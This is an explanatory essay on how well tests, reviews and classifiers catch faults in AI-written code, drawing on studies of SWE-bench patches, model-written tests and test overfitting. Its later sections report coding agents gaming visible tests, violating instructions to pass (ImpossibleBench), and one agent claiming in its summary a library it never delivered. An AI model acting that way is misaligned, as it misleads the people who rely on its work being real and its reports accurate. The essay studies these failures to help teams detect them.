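At the company that doubled its output, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes at the end of the study than at the start, and a developer's share of reverts did not rise after they began using AI. He and colleagues also checked whether developers were later repairing their AI-written changes. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier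 in general. The remaining difference was well within what chance could produce.

This is the best evidence against the view that less human review must mean worse software. AI reviewers and tests may have caught the problems that people no longer caught, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the bugs that lead to reverts. The second explanation is plausible because few review comments concern defects. Either way, the company may have made a sensible trade as far as everyday quality is concerned.

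He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss some defects and incidents. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and reverts 1% of them, or 100. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 10, so a real increase of that size could go unnoticed. If ordinary breakages doubled, reverts would rise to around 200 and the company would notice at once.

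If the number of seriously harmful changes rose from one a month to five, and the company found and reverted every one, monthly reverts would rise from 100 to 104, an increase too small to distinguish from normal variation. The company would need roughly 50 months of records before the rise and 50 after it to detect the increase with reasonable confidence. A revert rate also counts a misplaced button the same as a leak of every customer's data.

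Growth in the number of changes can lower the revert rate even if the code doesn't improve. Changes at this company increased by roughly 9% a month. If programmers reverted exactly 1% of changes, each three months after merging, the reverts in any month would equal only 0.77% of that month's changes, because they would come from an earlier month with fewer changes. The distortion is smaller when reverts come sooner, as they often do, and larger when flaws take longer to notice.

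The study is also most likely to miss flaws that take a long time to surface. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, and the records end in April 2026. Suppose a kind of flaw takes 12 months to surface on average, with the same chance of discovery each month. About 34% of such flaws merged at the start of December would have surfaced by the end of April (1 − e^(−5/12)). Only 8% of those merged at the start of April, when output was highest, would have surfaced by then.

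## Why passing the tests does not show that a change is correct

At the company that doubled its output, more changes were skipping human review, which left more of the work to automated checks. Tests are well suited to a growing workload because a computer can run the same thousand tests on every change, and the last run checks as much as the first. Tests can also catch flaws that reviewers find hard to see. The reviewer of the "Nothing overdue" message might never have opened the nightly job that suspended paying customers, but a test that ran the job for a customer who owed nothing would have failed.

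Somebody has to think of a test before it can catch a fault. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a change plausible if it passes a particular set of tests, and correct only if it behaves as intended on every input the program should handle. A test suite runs the program on only a small sample of those inputs.

### Triggering a fault and recognising it

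A test misses a fault if its input doesn't make the faulty program give a different result from a correct one. It also misses the fault if its test oracle, the part of the test that specifies the right result, accepts a wrong one.

Suppose the subscription business gives students 50% off and voucher holders 60% off, and a customer who qualifies for both gets only the larger discount. An agent writes this function:

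```
def price_to_pay(price, is_student, has_voucher):
    discount = 0
    if is_student:
        discount = 50
    if has_voucher:
        discount = discount + 60
    amount_off = price * discount / 100
    amount_due = price - amount_off
    amount_due = round(amount_due, 2)
    return amount_due
```

The function adds the two discounts together. A student with a voucher gets 110% off, so on a £20 subscription the business owes the customer £2. Three tests fail to reveal this:

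| Test | Customer | Correct price | Function returns | Oracle accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | student, no voucher | £10 | £10 | exactly £10 | pass |
| B | voucher, not a student | £8 | £8 | exactly £8 | pass |
| C | student with voucher | £8 | −£2 | anything below £20 | pass |

Together, tests A and B run every line, but neither triggers the fault, because neither customer has both discounts. Test C triggers the fault but still passes, because its oracle checks only that the price went down, and −2 is less than 20. Test C would have failed if its oracle had accepted only £8.

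The expected result of £8 has to come from the business's pricing rule, because it can't be worked out from the code. If whoever wrote the test had run the function and copied its output, the expected result would be −£2, and the test would fail as soon as somebody fixed the bug.

A suite can also report success without checking anything, for instance if the software that runs the tests skips one or misreads its result. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early automatic repair tools that found some test setups checked only a crude stand-in for the correct output. They recommend recording each test's outcome so that a team can tell a skipped test from a passed one.

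### Coverage and mutation testing

A team can't count the faults its tests have missed, so it usually measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The simplest measure is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Test C alone reaches 100% line coverage.

Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes in the program that the tests have produced. Each `if` in the function has two outcomes, yes and no. Test C produces only the two yeses, so its branch coverage is 50%. Tests A and B together reach 100% on both measures but don't trigger the fault, because branch coverage counts each decision's outcomes separately and the fault needs a combination of them. This function has only four combinations. A function with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a million, yet two tests could give it full branch coverage, one with every outcome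 yes and one with every outcome no.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding any that behave exactly like the original.

In the example, changing the student discount from 50 to 40 makes test A fail, so the tests kill that mutant. Another mutant might replace `discount + 60` with `60`. All three tests still pass, so this mutant survives, which should prompt the tester to look more closely at students with vouchers. This mutant also happens to be the correct program. But a test with −£2 as its expected result would kill it, raising the mutation score even though that test passes only when the bug is present. A mutation score measures how well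 the tests detect changes to the current program, which is useful only if that program is correct.

### Do these measures predict which faults the tests catch?

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined code and tests that were both written by language models. Five models produced 233,300 solutions to short Python tasks from four benchmarks. The researchers compared each solution with a reference solution and found 73,785 faulty ones. They discarded 43,272 whose faults were easy to trigger, then kept only the remaining fault that was hardest to trigger for each task and model, which left 6,066.

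The researchers also had a model write a large pool of tests, then repeatedly drew small suites from it that matched the whole pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. On average, the suites chosen for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those for branch coverage 38.9%, and those for mutation score 32.2%. All three kinds of suite detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults, so the oracles caught roughly one in twenty of the faults that the inputs triggered. BigCodeBench supplied most of the faults, and the gap was widest for GPT-5-mini's faults on that benchmark, where the suites triggered around 80% and detected about 1%.

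The researchers had removed the easy bugs first, so these detection rates do not apply to bugs in general. In the full set of 73,785, the typical fault was triggered by about a third of the tests, and 16% of the faults were triggered by more than 99% of them. Some of the 6,066 may not be clear-cut mistakes. Half the solutions came from task descriptions with deliberate gaps or ambiguities, so a program could differ from the reference because it was based on another reasonable interpretation of an unclear request. No oracle could identify that difference as an error without information about which interpretation the reference used.

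Better oracles helped somewhat. When the researchers hid the faulty code and gave the model the task description and the inputs that triggered the fault, the detection rate of the suites they had chosen for mutation score rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The best result was 28.6%.

Coverage performs better in one setting that Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a real bug that its developers had later fixed. Models given the fixed version wrote some of the tests, and models given the buggy version wrote the others.

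With the fixed version, tests from models that achieved higher branch coverage also tended to catch more of the real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but it rests on only 13 data points. Within any single model's tests, the correlation was usually below 0.2. With the buggy version, the correlation was weak however the researchers grouped the data.

Coverage can therefore help a team choose a model to write tests that catch later breakages in code that already works. But when a team is deciding whether to merge a new change, the new code may already be wrong. In that situation, Zhao and colleagues found that coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests would expose the bug, and Hamidi's results agree.

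### What a run of passes can establish

A faulty program can pass its tests even if the oracle recognises every wrong result. Suppose a program gives wrong results on 1% of its inputs, and a tester tries 200 inputs at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The calculation also runs in the other direction. If *N* random tests all pass, the true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

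(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*.

After 200 passing tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. After 10,000, it could be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers use the function a million times a day, that rate would produce 300 wrong results daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 3 million passing tests.

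The 3/*N* rule requires each test to use a new input, drawn at random from the way people will really use the program, so running the same 200 tests every night for a year adds nothing. Most testers choose inputs by hand, and a good tester who tries zero, negative numbers and empty lists may find faults much faster than random sampling would. But the rule then doesn't apply, and there is no equally simple way to turn the passes into a failure rate. The rule is also of little use against attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random.

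If an oracle detects only a share *r* of wrong results, the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(*rN*). With an oracle that detects one wrong result in ten, 200 passes are consistent with a failure rate of 15%.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test the reliability of systems such as aircraft controls. Designers of such systems may want a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

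Testers normally fix bugs as they find them, but reaching the aircraft standard this way can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

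Programs that receive inputs rarely and run quickly in tests are an exception. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Some business software is closer to this than to flight control, and a computer can run the price function millions of times in an hour. But each result must be compared with a correct answer, and Butler and Finelli note that this check often makes a test take much longer than running the program alone. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

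Most software needs only modest assurance. For example, a few thousand well-chosen tests can give a team good reason to expect few wrong invoices. But they can't support a claim of full containment, because that claim covers the rare cases the tests are least likely to include.

### Wrong patches that passed in real projects

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests AI agents on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes its own fix, or patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after human engineers tried to screen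 out unfair or unclear ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an early study, from 2024, in which 31% of one agent's apparent successes had passed only because the tests were weak. That figure is for a single agent with a single model.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agents. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers edited for their own fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. A team can catch such failures by running all its tests.

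Wang's team used a language model to search for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results, and found them for 29.6% of the patches that passed the tests. A difference doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, because an issue report may allow several good solutions. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

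One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy gave an error when creating an ordinary point because it misidentified the coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developers corrected how it recognised imaginary numbers. The agent's patch instead switched off the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also allowed points that really did have imaginary coordinates. No test tried such a point in that mode, so the tests missed the new fault.

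In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on 11,041 passing patches from the benchmark's 30 leading agents. They first added tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. Then they had a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added tests to reject them. The new suites rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

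One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords. Twenty-five patches passed them without converting other values to text, and would have failed if the password had been stored as a number. The original tests ran the affected line, so a coverage report would not have revealed the weakness.

The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being fair. Yu and colleagues used the developers' fix as a guide when generating them, so a test could reject a good patch merely for differing from that fix. They looked for such tests and rewrote them, but Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can still reject valid alternatives. The rise from 11% to 19.8% also doesn't show that agents got worse, since the two teams studied different agents and used different methods.

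Both percentages also understate how often the tests missed wrong patches, because they are shares of the patches that passed, not of the patches that were wrong. For the top agent, the scores imply that 394 of 500 patches passed the original tests and 311 passed the harder ones, so the original tests let through 83 patches that the harder ones rejected. The original tests rejected the other 106. If all 106 were wrong, the original tests missed 83 of 189 wrong patches, or 44%. The true rate would be higher if some of the 106 were correct or if the harder tests also missed some wrong patches, and lower if the harder tests rejected some correct ones.

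### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its tests were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a good solution that used a different one would fail.

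The audit covered only tasks that models tended to fail, so it was suited to finding tests that reject good code but provides little evidence of how often the benchmark accepts bad code. OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on some of the tasks. Every model it examined could reproduce parts of a task or its official fix from memory. A model that remembers the fix can pass a task's tests even if it might fail on an unfamiliar problem.

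OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Many have tests that are too strict, but others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%.

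A test suite can thus reject correct changes over minor details and still accept changes that are wrong in substance, and adding more tests may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both kinds using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, scoring tests separately on how many correct patches they accept and how many incorrect ones they reject.

These benchmarks are still relevant to ordinary teams because their tests came from real projects. Developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not the hundreds of other solutions that agents might later submit. In a company, the tests for a change are often submitted with it, so they are less likely to require a function name that the author didn't use. But if the author misunderstood the task, the tests may reflect the same mistake.

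### Test results and merge decisions

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, judge a change by more than whether it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes by five AI models, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

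METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

These rejections don't mean that half of the changes were wrong. Maintainers gave reasons for each rejection, and many concerned code quality, such as a failure to follow the project's conventions. Other reasons were that the change didn't solve the problem or that it broke other code, and only those two directly contradict the test result. Some of the changes that maintainers accepted were probably faulty, given how many planted flaws reviewers missed in the experiments by Braz and Fregnan.

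The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026. Each model also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems. That seems likely for style problems but less certain for faults that neither the tests nor a reviewer has caught, because the model would get no feedback on them.

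### What ordinary tests leave out

Most tests check that a feature works for someone using it as intended. The test for the invoice download confirms that a customer with three invoices receives three. It doesn't check what happens when a customer has 30,000 invoices, when two people request the same file at once, or when the connection drops halfway through. These cases are awkward to set up, and some may depend on timing, so their tests can pass one day and fail the next. A test that checks only whether the answer is correct also misses the kind of inefficiency that Google's researchers measured in AI-written functions.

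Security needs tests of its own, as the leaky invoice download showed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out to measure the security of agent-written code as well as its reliability. It also includes a small trial in which an agent attempted five SWE-bench tasks. The agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but fully solved only one task, and its patches broke an average of 15% of the tests that had passed before. A team that saw only "80% of tests passed" would have badly misjudged the work, though five tasks from a single project are far too few to estimate a general rate.

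Unrequested behaviour is the hardest to test for. All 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected had passed the benchmark's tests, but 27% differed from the developers' fix because they changed more of the program's behaviour than the fix did. Some of those extra changes may have been harmless. A test can confirm that the invoice function returns the right three invoices. To confirm that the function does nothing else, a test would have to record every file it opens, every database entry it alters and every message it sends, and compare them with a list of what it is allowed to do. Without such a list, a function that returned the right invoices and also sent a copy to a stranger could pass every test in the suite.

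## When the AI that writes the code also writes or sees the tests

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests had never seen the agents' patches. In everyday work, an agent often writes the tests for its own change or repeatedly reruns existing tests while it edits. The tests and the code are then no longer independent, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct. If the agent bases its tests on faulty code, it may record the faulty behavior as the expected result. An agent that keeps adjusting its code until the visible tests pass may also end up with code that doesn't do the task.

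### Tests that confirm a bug

If a tester runs the faulty price function and copies its output into a test, the test will expect −£2. A language model can make the same mistake just by reading the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how often this happens in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. As in their study of coverage, 11 models wrote tests for 318 Java methods after reading either the buggy or the fixed code. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 13 settings.

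The researchers ran every test on both the buggy and the fixed version. A test that passes only on the buggy version confirms the bug, and a test that passes only on the fixed version exposes it.

One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, compares two pieces of text. Java can store text in several forms, including a `String`, which a program can't edit, and a `StringBuilder`, which it can. The method should return true whenever the characters match, whatever form the text is in. The buggy version relies on `String`'s own comparison, which returns false if the other text is not a `String`. It therefore returns false for "abc" and "abc" when one of them is in a `StringBuilder`. A model that had read this code wrote a test that amounts to the following:

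```
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

`assertFalse` passes only if the result is false, so the test passes on the buggy code. Once somebody fixes the method, the test fails, and the fix appears to have broken something. A developer who trusts the tests might undo the fix.

When models read the buggy code instead of the fixed code, the average share of tests that confirmed the bug rose from 0.46% to 3.84%, and the share that exposed it fell from 8.51% to 2.98%. Models that read the buggy code therefore wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that exposed it. Most tests did neither. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so they would not block a fix, but they also did not show that one was needed.

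Models that exposed a larger share of bugs when they read the fixed code also tended to confirm a larger share when they read the buggy code (correlation 0.72). A plausible reason is that these models follow code more accurately, including its mistakes. All the models are well behind those of late 2026, but this correlation gives little reason to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

Retries made the problem worse. The models received error messages for three rounds so that they could repair tests that had failed to run. When they could see the buggy code, they gained an average of 32 tests that confirmed a bug and only 18 that exposed one.

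### Writing tests without seeing the code

As a remedy, Zhao's team had each model read a method and describe what it was meant to do, with a warning that the code might be wrong. The model then wrote tests from the description, without the method's code. The researchers compared this with several alternatives:

| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Confirmed the bug | Exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
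| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Buggy code and an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| No code or description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |

The improvement came from replacing the buggy code with a description. Adding a description or an instruction to look for bugs made little difference while the code was still visible, and when the code was removed with nothing in its place, the models had to guess.

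Even so, the remedy only partly worked. With its best version, a model exposed the bug in 87 of the 318 methods on average, up from 45 when it read the buggy code, but still missed 73% of the bugs. About 18% of the tests also failed on both the buggy and the fixed code, because they expected something the method was never supposed to do. Roughly one in five failures on the buggy code therefore pointed to the real bug, and somebody would have to work out which ones.

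The description can also repeat the bug. Two people read all 636 descriptions that two of the models had written with the best version of the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro presented the buggy behaviour as intended in 15% of its descriptions, and Qwen3-Coder-Plus did so in 21%. They gave the correct behaviour in 62% and 47%, respectively. A model describing the faulty price function could easily write that a customer's discounts are added together, because nothing in the code indicates that the business gives only the larger one.

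### Who checks the specification?

A specification states what the code should do, and it is more useful for testing if it doesn't come from the code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had two models write 48 versions of eight small Python functions from short requests that left some requirements unstated. Thirty versions were faulty. One of the models also wrote all the tests, without being shown any of the code.

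The tester's tests caught 18 of the 30 faulty versions when it had only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. They caught all 30 when it also had a list of four or five rules for each function and wrote one test per rule. For example, `clamp(x, lo, hi)` forces a number into a range, and its rules require an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. Without the rules, the tester caught the missing error in two of six faulty versions.

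Adding more tests helped little without the rules. A tester given neither the rules nor the instruction about edge cases caught none of the 30, and only three with twice as many tests. The rules also prevented false alarms on three other functions, where tests based on the request alone rejected correct code in 33% of checks and tests based on the rules never did.

The study's design partly explains the perfect score. The researchers wrote the requests, the rules and the final checks, and the models didn't see the rules when they wrote the code. A team with a list of rules would probably give it to the code's author too, leaving fewer bugs to catch. But tests based on rules also did better on code from outside the study. On functions from two widely used libraries, they caught 90% of the bugs, compared with 40% for tests based on the request.

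Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged the rules. Removing those about invalid input cut the number of bugs caught from 30 to 6. They don't regard this as a silent failure, since the remaining tests were still accurate. But a team without the full list would see only that every test had passed. Some of Hamidi and colleagues' task descriptions also had deliberate gaps, which may help to explain why they gained so little from hiding the code.

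In another trial, the researchers added a rule that specified the buggy behavior. The tests still caught all 30 faulty versions because the correct rule was also on the list, but 15 of the 87 tests now expected a wrong result. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, the tests would have treated the bug as correct behavior.

An AI can draft the rules, but in this study it mostly restated the normal case and left out rules for error conditions that the request hadn't mentioned. Those missing rules were the ones that caught the bugs, so someone who knows the business has to supply them. Reading five rules takes much less time than reading the code, which makes it a good use of a busy reviewer's time. Noticing a missing rule is harder, and most reviewers in the negative-number experiment overlooked a similar gap.

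### Code that fits the tests

Before language models could write useful programs, researchers already knew that code could fit its tests too closely. Early tools for automated program repair made many small edits to a faulty program and kept any version that passed all its tests. The developers of GenProg, one such tool, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only two defects.

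Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could do little except delete code, and it correctly fixed three defects. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using tests that rejected the bad patches, and it produced no patches.

Programmers call this overfitting, a term from machine learning for a system that does well on the examples used to build it and worse on others. Smith, Barr and colleagues measured it in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* using 998 buggy versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two separate test suites, so the researchers could use one to guide the repair and hold back the other. The median patch from GenProg passed every guiding test but only 75% of the held-out ones.

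One of the programs was meant to return the median of three numbers. GenProg produced a patch for it with a nonsensical rule that returns the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six guiding tests had a second number smaller than the first. Its input was 2, 0, 1, where the third number is the median, so the patched program passed. Given 6, 2, 8, the patched program returned 8 instead of 6. The student's original program had failed one of the seven held-out tests, and the patched version failed two.

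Unlike GenProg, which searched blindly, a language model can read both the task and the tests, but it can still produce code that passes the available tests and fails others. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed AI-written tests and found that 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model had not yet revised these patches in response to the AI-written tests, so the failures reflect weak tests and ordinary mistakes more than tailoring code to the tests.

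*AgentSWE* (2026) gives clearer evidence of tailoring. Coding agents had to build, edit or improve other AI agents, using a few visible cases while the researchers held others back. The agents fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 improvement runs and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered a result. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised its score on the visible cases by 59.4 points while its score on the held-out cases fell by 15.1. Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch ended with at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Those eleven were the runs with high visible scores, so they aren't typical, but they are the ones a team would most likely have accepted.

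A low score on held-out cases could result from tailoring or from those cases being harder. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by changing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions, and an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The leading models of 2025 often passed, and stronger models generally passed more often.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) deals with the ambiguity by comparing agents with existing solutions. In a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores dropped more on the hidden buildings than those of the best-known designs. About half of the extra drop was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The benchmark also analyzes failed attempts on the seven tasks where visible scores were the poorest guide to hidden scores. In five of them, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on cases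 like the hidden ones. This neglect is probably easier to correct than a habit of violating instructions, but a team that sees only the visible results can't tell the two apart.

### What hidden tests restore

It helps to have somebody else write the tests and keep them hidden from the agent. The expected results then no longer come from the code, so a test is much less likely to confirm the code's bugs, and the agent can't shape its code to fit tests it hasn't seen. But if another AI model writes the hidden tests, it may misread the task in the same way as the agent.

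A team shouldn't hide every test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests on the same code. Showing the agents the tests for earlier requests raised pass rates by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with usable comparisons. These tests helped the agents avoid breaking features that already worked. They also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on, so part of the gain came from information the task hadn't supplied. A sensible compromise is to show the tests for existing behaviour, hide those for the new feature, and specify in advance any names the hidden tests need.

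### What repeated use gives away

Hidden tests lose some of their value each time the agent learns the result. Suppose a hidden suite lets through 10% of wrong patches. An agent that submits one wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing. If it can submit ten different wrong patches, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This assumes that the attempts are unrelated. The chance is lower if the agent keeps making the same mistake, and may be higher if it learns from each failure. A count of passed tests is enough to learn from. In the course that Smith and colleagues studied, students could submit their programs as often as they liked, and each time learned only how many hidden tests they had passed. Their final programs also overfitted, and the difference between them and the repair tools' patches was small enough to be due to chance.

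More detailed feedback reveals more about the tests. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the reports that agents received after a failure included the expected answers, so the score couldn't distinguish a better algorithm from memorised answers. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the answers from the reports and kept 107 of the 258 examples for a final test that the agents never ran.

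A company can't always withhold its results like this, because somebody has to fix the bugs that hidden tests find. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method that hides 30% to 60% of the tests. In production use, a hidden test that fails becomes visible so that the AI can work on the problem. This is reasonable, but the test is then no longer hidden, and somebody has to write a new one to replace it. This happens more often as agents submit more changes.

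### Passing hidden tests without delivering the work

Hidden tests also miss any requirement that nobody turned into a test. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, one using a Claude model and the other a GPT model, to rebuild a web table in a different programming framework. The agents had to deliver it as a library, a set of parts that other developers could reuse. The researchers' 222 tests checked how the table behaved. A test can't click on a library directly, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

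In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests as often as they liked but saw only each test's name and whether it had passed. One of these agents never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. In the other 11 runs, the agents delivered libraries that passed 221 or 222.

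In seven of those 11 runs, some of the table's working features were in the demonstration page, and the corresponding parts of the library were unused or missing. Ma and colleagues disabled the unused parts to confirm that they did nothing, and the scores stayed the same. One agent passed 221 tests without delivering any library, although its closing summary listed the table's parts as implemented.

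Instructions helped the Claude agent more than the GPT agent. The Claude agent used its library properly in all three runs when the researchers described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, but in only one of three with looser instructions. The GPT agent left parts of the library unused or missing in every run where it used the tests, whichever instructions it had. The study covered only two agents and one task, so it can't show how common this is elsewhere.

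The 222 tests were accurate, and the table passed them. The task description had asked for reusable parts, but no test checked for them. An unused library is harder to spot than a missing one, which a reviewer could notice from the list of files. The unused code is there and looks complete, so the reviewer would have to trace which code the demonstration page was running.

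## What a single classifier can and cannot decide

A careful reader of the rebuilt web table's code could have noticed that the demonstration page wasn't using the library, which 222 tests failed to detect. A language model acting as a classifier can read every change this way, including code that no test runs, and decide whether to accept the change.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier scores each change on how likely it is to be harmful, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a team blocks every change that scores 70 or more. The function that lets any customer download anyone's invoices scores 60, so the team merges it. Another change deletes customers' records when they close their accounts. It is legitimate but looks alarming, so it scores 75 and the team blocks it.

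Lowering the threshold to 50 would block the leaky function, but it would also block every good change that scores between 50 and 70. Raising it to 80 would let through the deletion feature, along with any harmful change that scores between 70 and 80. No threshold gets both of these changes right, because the good one scores higher than the harmful one. With a given classifier, a team can therefore lower the miss rate only by accepting more false alarms, and to lower both it needs a classifier whose scores better separate harmful changes from good ones.

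Many AI reviewers answer only yes or no, but their instructions can change how often they reject code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge whether 1,036 short programs met written requirements. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. When they also had to explain and fix any fault, the rates were 16.0% and 0.8%.

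Farrag later found that 79 of the 424 programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs, and some of these apparent false alarms had correctly flagged such programs. With corrected labels, the false alarm rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

### Ten dangerous changes in ten thousand

Suppose a company's developers and agents submit 10,000 changes a month, of which 10 are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous changes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 9 and misses 1. It also flags 2% of 9,990 good changes, or about 200. The share of its flags that are real is

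9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%.

A 2% false alarm rate sounds low, but there are 999 good changes for every dangerous one.

The table shows what happens when the company moves the threshold. It assumes that reading a flagged change takes 20 minutes, and that the scores of good and dangerous changes each follow a bell curve of the same width. Real scores won't fit this exactly, so the top and bottom rows are the least reliable.

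| Dangerous changes caught | Missed per month | False alarms per month | Flags that are real | Hours to read the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 54% | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 22% | 11 |
| 90% | 1 | 200 | 4% | 70 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1,560 | 0.6% | 520 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 4,030 | 0.2% | 1,350 |

A reviewer who spends eight hours a week on review has about 35 hours a month. Checking the flags in the 90% row would take all the review time of two such reviewers, and checking those in the 99% row would take 15 reviewers. Reading all 10,000 changes would take 3,333 hours, or 96 reviewers. The classifier in the 90% row is therefore well worth using, because it saves about 98% of the reading and still puts nine of the ten dangerous changes in front of a person.

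Reviewers still have to find the nine bad changes among the flags. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 96% of the time, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers in this position will miss some of the nine. The company could skip this review by letting the classifier block changes without appeal, but it would then lose 200 good changes a month.

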